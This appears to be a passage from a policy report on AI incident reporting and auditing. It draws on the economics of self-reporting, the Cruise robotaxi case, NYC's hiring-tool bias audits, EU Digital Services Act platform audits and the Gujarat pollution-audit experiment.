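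A threshold that excludes this incident is too high for a law meant to warn the state about dangerous models. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about risks for future policy, and argues that California needs to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. If companies have to report only after a death or a catastrophe, the evidence arrives too late to be much use.

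The EU's definition is wider, but it still requires actual harm. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the models before they reached another company, the near miss would probably not have met the definition. Herbosch considers the July incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

The AI Office does not seem to have a full count of incidents either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. It probably asked because the companies' own reports had not answered those questions. An open letter to EU leaders that month, which Uuk summarises, called for the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare.

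### When silence is cheaper

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the standard economic model. A company that cares only about money reports a violation only if reporting costs less than the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty

Suppose an authority has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an unreported incident and would then fine the company €15 million. Staying silent would cost the company €1.5 million on average. If reporting the incident would reveal a breach that brings the same fine, reporting would cost ten times as much.

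A discount on the fine can make reporting cheaper than silence, but it has to be large. With a 50 per cent discount, a company that reported would pay €7.5 million, which is still five times the expected cost of staying silent. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the discount exceeds 90 per cent. In general, the discount must be greater than one minus the chance of discovery, so if the authority discovered 40 per cent of unreported incidents, a discount of just over 60 per cent would be enough. Raising the fine does not change this calculation if the fine for companies that report rises in proportion.

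Kaplow and Shavell propose charging a company that reports a violation slightly less than it would pay on average if it stayed silent, here just under €1.5 million. A company deciding how carefully to test its product still expects to pay about €1.5 million for a violation whether or not it reports, so it has the same reason to be careful. The authority also saves the cost of investigating companies that come forward. The scheme works only if the authority keeps checking companies that don't report.

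Many incidents involve no breach of the law, so the only possible fine is for failing to report. Reporting still has costs, such as repairs and lost customers, which a company that stays silent bears only if the incident is discovered. Suppose the fine is €15 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. If the other costs come to €3 million, silence is cheaper than reporting, because its expected cost is 10 per cent of €18 million, or €1.8 million. Reporting is cheaper if those costs are only €1 million, since the expected cost of silence is then €1.6 million.

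The small CV company, with a turnover of €10 million, has much less financial reason to report. Its maximum fine is €300,000, so with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected fine for not reporting is at most €30,000. That might not cover a proper investigation of the incident. The chance of discovery is probably below 10 per cent, because applicants cannot see the harm.

The EU Act makes self-reporting a factor in fines but guarantees no specific discount, so a lawyer advising the CV company could not say how much a report would reduce its fine. A published discount would encourage reporting, though probably less than a higher chance of unreported harm being discovered.

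Evidence from environmental law supports the model. A US programme can reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Leniency and inspections together seem to encourage disclosure more than either does alone.

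### Crash reports and the Cruise case

The best record of AI harm reporting covers car crashes in the United States. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order that required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been active in the 30 seconds before the crash. They had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA publishes the reports with the companies' names. By May 2022 it had received reports of 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving.

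Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver-assistance crashes, but its cars send crash data back to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. The counts therefore do not show which company is safest, and NHTSA warned against comparing companies for this reason. When companies must report only the harm they know about, those that monitor their products look worse, and AI providers will face the same problem.

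The best-known failure under the order began with a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

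Cruise staff met NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and city officials the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some of the meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent to NHTSA after one day and ten days.

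The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV said Cruise had shown it footage that ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise disputed this. The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

The fines came much later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. California's utilities commission, which also licensed the service, collected $112,500 from Cruise in June 2024. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million that September. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

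Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, although it also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

Cruise's silence is hard to explain as a sensible gamble, because the victim was alive, the police had attended and the full video existed. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Companies can therefore conceal harm even when discovery is likely and would seriously damage them, and a better discount for self-reporting would not necessarily have changed what those staff did. The DMV limited the harm because it could demand the raw video and suspend a permit within days.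 The maker of CV software has no permit to lose, and its logs may be the only record of what happened.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The company also withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes that year as confidential business information, so the public could see that a crash had occurred but not how. In June 2025, NHTSA had extended the order's one-day reporting deadline to five days.

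### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984, now generally within 30 days. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Hospitals had no duty to report at the time, so manufacturers often did not hear about the problems either. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report as well.

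Late reports are easier to count than events that were never reported. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed about 71 per cent within 30 days of learning of the event and nearly 14 per cent late, most of those after more than six months. The remaining reports had missing or invalid dates. Three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that an authority could reduce late reporting considerably by pursuing a few firms.

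The record for AI devices is sparser. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 reports for 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and a few devices accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices may have caused very little harm, but harm may also have gone unreported. A doctor who misses a tumour after software has marked a scan as clear may never suspect the software. The FDA's reporting form was also designed for devices that break, and it has no field for recording, for instance, that a model performs worse on patients unlike those in its training data.

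A report can also reach the regulator without helping the public. In 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that device manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 through a summary programme whose reports were not in the FDA's public database. Surgeons who looked up a device in that database would have seen only part of its record. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the data.

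### Reports from outside the company

Most proposals for checking self-reports are meant to make discovery more likely, an approach that follows from the economic model. The simplest is to take reports from the people affected. Anyone with grounds to think a company has breached the EU AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

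Colorado's notice could help here, because rejected applicants will at least learn that software played a part. They may also ask for the software's name and its developer, correct wrong data and request a human review. But nobody can tell from one applicant's notice that the software rejects older people more often, so somebody would have to collect many notices. The state is unlikely to do that on its current budget. The legislature assumed that the attorney general's department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post to implement the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

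Researchers can find flaws that individual users would miss. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on software security, where outsiders routinely report vulnerabilities to manufacturers. Researchers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, beyond security, and promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for work that followed the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

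The legal promise matters because many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that finds serious flaws. The main practical objection is that companies could receive too many reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program, ended their rewards for security reports in January 2026 after receiving many worthless ones written with AI. Standard forms would make such reports easier to sort, but someone would still have to read them. The proposal also suits chatbots, which anyone can sign up to use, better than hiring tools. CV software runs behind an employer's login, so a researcher would need the employer's help or would have to submit matched fake applications.

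Employees are often the only people who know that a report is false. SB 53 protects those who disclose certain dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At Cruise, the employees who knew about the dragging included people in communications and government affairs, who would probably not have qualified under such a rule. EU law is broader, protecting employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

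Public databases collect incidents that are already publicly known. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Growing press interest may explain part of the increase. The database can help check whether a company reported an incident that journalists had covered, but it will miss the unnoticed failures that worry critics of hiring software.

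Aviation has a better model for reporting such cases. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar body for AI would let an engineer at the CV company report a suspicious gap in the scores without first having to prove it was a serious incident.

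## What happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors?

Auditors report failures by the companies that pay them, but those companies influence what the auditors test and, in New York City, whether the public sees the result. Two laws have been in force long enough to provide evidence. New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's largest online platforms have published yearly audits since late 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online content, advertising and recommendation algorithms. The audits that US frontier developers promised under a White House accord in 2026 are too recent to judge.

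### Which hiring tools New York covers

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires the deployer to obtain an independent audit. The deployer is any employer or employment agency that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. The deployer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

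The company that sells the tool has no duty under the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few providers are likely to have their headquarters there. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, lets a provider commission an audit of its tool, but the employer is still responsible for making sure an audit exists.

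A tool falls under the law only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so "substantially" only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers buy the same CV-ranking software. One gives the ranking half the weight in its decision and a work sample and references a quarter each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally and doesn't need one. Groves and colleagues found that providers had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted the city to delete the words "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use that phrase to declare themselves exempt.

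### The impact ratio

The audit compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and races. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the CV software selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6.

US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. A ratio of 0.6 is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove illegal discrimination, which is also possible at a ratio of 0.9.

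New York also requires ratios for each combination of sex and race, which can reveal a gap that the totals hide:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |

In this invented example, the software selects 40 per cent of men, women, white applicants and Black applicants alike. The ratio of selection rates is therefore 1.0 for sex alone and for race alone, and the problem appears only when sex and race are combined.

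If a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a gap at the top of the ranking. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 51 per cent of the men and 49 per cent of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. But if 18 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women reach the top tier, and the employer interviews only that tier, the ratio that affects applicants is 0.67, which the audit does not have to report.

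The audit also leaves out age and disability, so software that marked down every applicant over fifty could get a perfect result.

An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 has to publish it but can keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to fix anything. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use the published figure against the employer. Publication is therefore the main source of legal risk, so an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish.

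### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. In the autumn of 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit.

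The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. It might have an audit that the students failed to find, or it might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Employers do not have to register or explain that decision, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge it.

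Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law but still used them elsewhere. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so retailers or warehouses might have behaved differently. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar result by a different method in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024 and found them for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

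New York could adopt the EU AI Act's requirement to record and register a claimed exemption. The city could then check the employers that claim their tools are exempt, and each employer would have to write little more than a page of explanation.

### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. That is hard to reconcile with what auditors told Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people working on these audits and related services. Some said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it.

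Selective publication would explain the difference. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination case could cost much more, so a lawyer might well advise a client to keep a bad audit private. They could not prove that this happened. They found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, but the employer may have stopped using the tool, and it did not answer their questions.

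In Gerchick and colleagues' larger sample of 116 audits in 44 reports, 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since an audit usually contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to count it. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit that compared only men and women would have missed them.

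Employers therefore do publish some bad results. The bigger problem may be that a good result often means little, because many applicants do not state their race or sex and the auditor has to leave them out. Suppose the software selects 50 per cent of men and 45 of the 100 women who stated their sex, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not answer. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

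Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the real audits. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely, since the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. Some of the audits lacked this information for more applicants than they included.

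About one report in six used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow if an employer has too little data. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't depend on which group an applicant belongs to, so the ratios between groups would be close to 1.0 however biased the real tool was. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

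Employers may also pool their data with data from the provider's other customers. This gives the auditor a larger sample, but readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report. If one employer interviews the top tenth of applicants and another interviews the top half, the pooled figures may not reflect either employer's results.

Tracking an employer's audits over time is also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one. The city keeps no central collection. Requiring employers to file every audit with the department would solve this cheaply and make it harder to withdraw a bad audit.

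### What the city means by an independent auditor

The city's rules require an independent auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the provider or has a significant financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, because otherwise no commercial auditor could qualify.

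Nobody licenses the auditors or sets their qualifications, and they may sell other services to the companies they audit. Groves and colleagues found that many of their interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. Several also sold advice on AI governance, and two said this paid better than auditing. An auditor who hopes to win a larger consulting contract has a reason to keep the client happy, though none of the interviewees reported softening a result.

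The interviewees disagreed about whether auditors should also advise the clients they audit. Two thought that an auditor should never tell a client how to fix a tool, and refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. Another argued that working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. This argument has some merit because so much data is missing, but a company could get that help from a firm that doesn't also issue the audit. In some early cases, another department of the same employer did the audit. The ban on auditors who work for the employer seems to prohibit this.

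The client's control over data probably weakens an audit more than the fee does. Some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access only after the early results showed a problem. When an employer hires the auditor, the provider often holds the data and has no duty to hand it over. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a provider to get what the audit needed, and others encountered confidentiality agreements.

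*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law lets a company leave out data from particular periods if it discloses the choice. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor did not intend to do this, but a reader of the published summary would have trouble noticing if another firm did.

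Auditors also sometimes guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. An audit based on that assumption would have been worthless even if the auditor had no financial ties to the client.

### The city's enforcement

The department relied on complaints to find violations. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

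In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one.

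A second look at 32 companies turned up 16 more potential violations, though some of the companies may have had a good explanation. The department could have found many of these cases without new powers, so the low number of known violations under Local Law 144 is poor evidence that employers obey it.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, one of the busiest auditors under the law. The department has since gained more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. In a November client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before an October council hearing on AI, according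 to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

The department enforces many consumer and labour laws, so it may put this new energy into enforcing other laws. More inspectors would help with employers that have plainly ignored the law. They would help less with an employer that gives its ranking tool exactly a third of the weight, because the law doesn't require that employer to have an audit.

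### How the EU's platform audits differ

The DSA leaves less for the audited company to decide. It requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services these are and publishes the list, so anyone can see when a report is missing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) names two services on the list, Temu and XNXX.com, that had not published a report by December 2025. Both had joined the list only in mid-2024, so their reports were not necessarily late.

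Under Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform still selects and pays the auditor, but their relationship is restricted more tightly than in New York. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so in the 12 months after it. It may audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. Under these rules, several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed could not have combined their audits with advice on the same matters.

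The auditor must give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must also recommend improvements and a timetable. The platform then has a month to explain how it will make the improvements, or to justify refusing and say what it will do instead. By contrast, an employer in New York can publish a bad result and take no further action.

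Most of the auditors are large accounting and consulting firms. In the first round, Ernst & Young audited Google and Meta, while FTI Consulting audited X. Such firms have reputations to protect, and they have enough other clients that losing one platform would not ruin them. They also sell many services to large technology companies, and the 12-month ban covers only work related to the matters they audit.

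### What the platform auditors found

These auditors often find fault with their clients. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round of reports, published by November 2024, received either an adverse opinion or a qualified one, meaning one with a significant reservation. KPMG, which sells services related to the DSA, counts 16 of the same 19 reports (84 per cent) as negative. In 2025 it found that 19 of 23 platforms had received a negative overall opinion.

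The overall opinions make the platforms look worse than the opinions on individual obligations do, because one failed obligation is generally enough for a negative overall result. For individual obligations, the share of negative opinions fell from 11 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025, while the share of positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent. Platforms may have improved after the first round, as the law intends, but auditors could also have become more lenient or come to accept their clients' interpretations.

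Wikipedia's audit results are hard to interpret. In 2024 it was the only platform without a negative opinion, but a year later it had the highest share of negative opinions. Its compliance may have got worse, but such a large change in one year suggests that the audit changed too. Part of the increase comes from KPMG's method, which took the single opinion Wikipedia's auditor gave on each article of the law and counted it once for every obligation in that article.

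Auditors were toughest on duties they could check against records. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In 2025, 43 per cent of the opinions on this duty were negative. An auditor can test compliance by sampling reports and looking for the replies.

Auditors were much less decisive about whether platforms had properly assessed the risks they pose to society, such as harm to children or to elections. Only 5 per cent of opinions on this duty were negative, while 45 per cent were positive with comments, and in 18 per cent the auditor reached no conclusion. Yet the Commission has sent platforms more requests for information on this subject than on any other. KPMG attributes the many comments partly to the duty's broad and subjective wording.

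Vague duties also give the audited company more influence. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the DSA Observatory notes that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Even an honest auditor who applies such a benchmark may confirm only that the platform met its own standard, much as the maker of CV software confirms only that it met its own bias threshold when it sets one under the EU AI Act.

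Outside researchers have found the reports hard to rely on. Zornetta (2026) examined the first 19 and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency reporting. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who studied audits of recommendation algorithms and targeted advertising, note that little is known about whether current methods detect violations. KPMG says that many reports do not consistently explain how the auditor tested compliance with each obligation.

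### The auditors and the Commission on X

The Commission's investigations provide a rare check on the auditors' opinions. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation. Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and lacked transparency. X also obstructed researchers who wanted access to its public data.

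X had published its second audit report at around the same time. According to KPMG, the auditor gave X only positive opinions on individual obligations, some with comments. The overall opinion was negative, but only because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor had apparently not reported a violation on any of the three matters for which the Commission fined X, even though the Commission had published its provisional objections to all three in July 2024.

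It seems unlikely that X fixed the problems before the audit, although the auditor and the Commission were not necessarily judging the same months. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission gave X 60 working days to propose measures on the checkmark and 90 to end the other two breaches, so it evidently thought the breaches were continuing. The auditor may also have reached no conclusion on some of these points, since KPMG found that several auditors avoided judging matters under investigation. In that case, the auditor did not clear X on those points, but it did not warn anyone about them either.

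The difference could come from the auditor's dependence on its client or from the nature of the questions. Whether a checkmark deceives people is a matter of legal interpretation, and an accounting firm has less authority to settle it than the Commission. An auditor might also confirm that an advertising archive exists and contains the required fields, while a researcher using it finds that searches fail. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the published opinions would probably look the same under both.

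The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the European Commission was investigating the platforms. X's auditor gave a negative opinion for the same reason. Auditors have some grounds for caution, because the Commission has powers to obtain evidence that they may never see. But this caution undermines the purpose of the audits. In its detailed audit rules, the Commission describes auditors as having a special role in assessing compliance "early on", so that their findings can inform supervision. If auditors wait for the Commission to decide the most disputed questions, it learns little from them about the platforms it worries about most.

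KPMG reports that the Commission had concluded only three of its investigations by January 2026. Two ended with binding commitments from the platform and one with the fine on X. For most of the auditors' positive opinions, no regulator has yet published a finding showing whether they were right.

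## What makes an auditor independent?

An auditor is independent if it loses nothing by reporting a problem. To achieve this, most rules limit the auditor's other ties to the company, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers stopped polluting factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and had other experts recheck the auditors' work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

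### Finding a problem and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in accounting research. It amounts to a multiplication:

audit quality = chance of finding the problem × chance of reporting it once found

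An auditor's chance of finding a problem depends largely on skill and access, while independence mainly affects its chance of reporting the problem. Suppose CV software marks down older applicants, and an auditor has an 80 per cent chance of noticing. If the auditor reports everything it finds, the quality of the audit, meaning the chance that the problem is both found and reported, is 80 per cent. If it reports only half of what it finds, the quality is 40 per cent. Even an expert who found every problem would reach only 50 per cent by reporting half of them.

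An auditor that hopes for future fees is less likely to report a problem. Suppose the audit firm makes a profit of €20,000 a year from the CV company and expects to keep it as a client for five more years, so €100,000 is at stake. If a bad report has a 60 per cent chance of losing the client, reporting the problem costs the firm €60,000 on average. If silence has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the firm €500,000 in damages and lost business, not reporting costs €25,000 on average. Many auditors would report the problem anyway, but if half did not, the chance of reporting would be 50 per cent.

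DeAngelo argued that large audit firms do better work because they have more to lose. Suppose a firm finds a problem in a client's accounts, and hiding it would carry a 5% chance of exposure and a €2 million loss if exposed. Silence would then cost the firm €100,000 on average, so it should report the problem if keeping quiet is worth less than that. This reasoning is weaker for the partner in charge of the account, whose bonus may depend on that one client.

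A regulator could change the auditor's incentives in two ways, both used in the Gujarat experiment. It could assign the auditor and fix the fee, so that a negative report would cost the auditor nothing. It could also thoroughly recheck one audit in five, in which case staying silent about a problem would cost even the smaller firm €100,000.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send the results to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

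Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random for the new rules, which ran for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

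- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were the backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

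Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of the plants under the old rules. For particulates (dust and soot) from boilers, the auditors hired by those plants reported 93 per cent of readings within the legal limit, but the backchecks found only 41 per cent within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure is less likely to attract attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

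Under the new rules, that share dropped to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned, so the improvement did not come from better auditors. False reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

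About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports this as a fall of 28 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the board was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants under the old rules inflate the estimate, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings nearly halves it. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

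Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the package worked, because random assignment, the fixed fee and the backchecks all began together. They argue that each part needs the others. A fixed fee alone would let plants keep shopping for a lenient auditor. An assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip the measurements, and an auditor whom nobody checked could take a bribe.

The researchers do have some evidence on two of the parts. At plants under the new rules, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after a recent backcheck. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

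The board approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported the study. The plants are paying for the audits again, but software now assigns the auditors and each plant pays a fixed amount.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require auditors to be assigned at random. However, one clause still mentions audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, so it is unclear whether some companies can still choose their auditors. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. If a government official's report conflicts with the auditor's, the official's report prevails.

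### How much of this applies to AI?

The results of Gujarat's old system are strong evidence against relying on rotation and the threat of losing a licence. The system had both, and more than a quarter of the readings were still false.

Audits of hiring tools are probably the closest AI equivalent. Many companies need them, and the impact ratio is a standard number that a second team could recalculate. But a backchecker in Gujarat took a fresh sample from the chimney or outlet pipe, whereas one checking a hiring tool might receive the same data as the auditor. If the company had already removed unfavourable records, both would calculate the same wrong ratio.

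Backchecks are also harder to use when an audit depends on judgement. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a platform has properly assessed its risks to children, so paying auditors for agreeing with a backchecker would reward them for guessing the backchecker's opinion.

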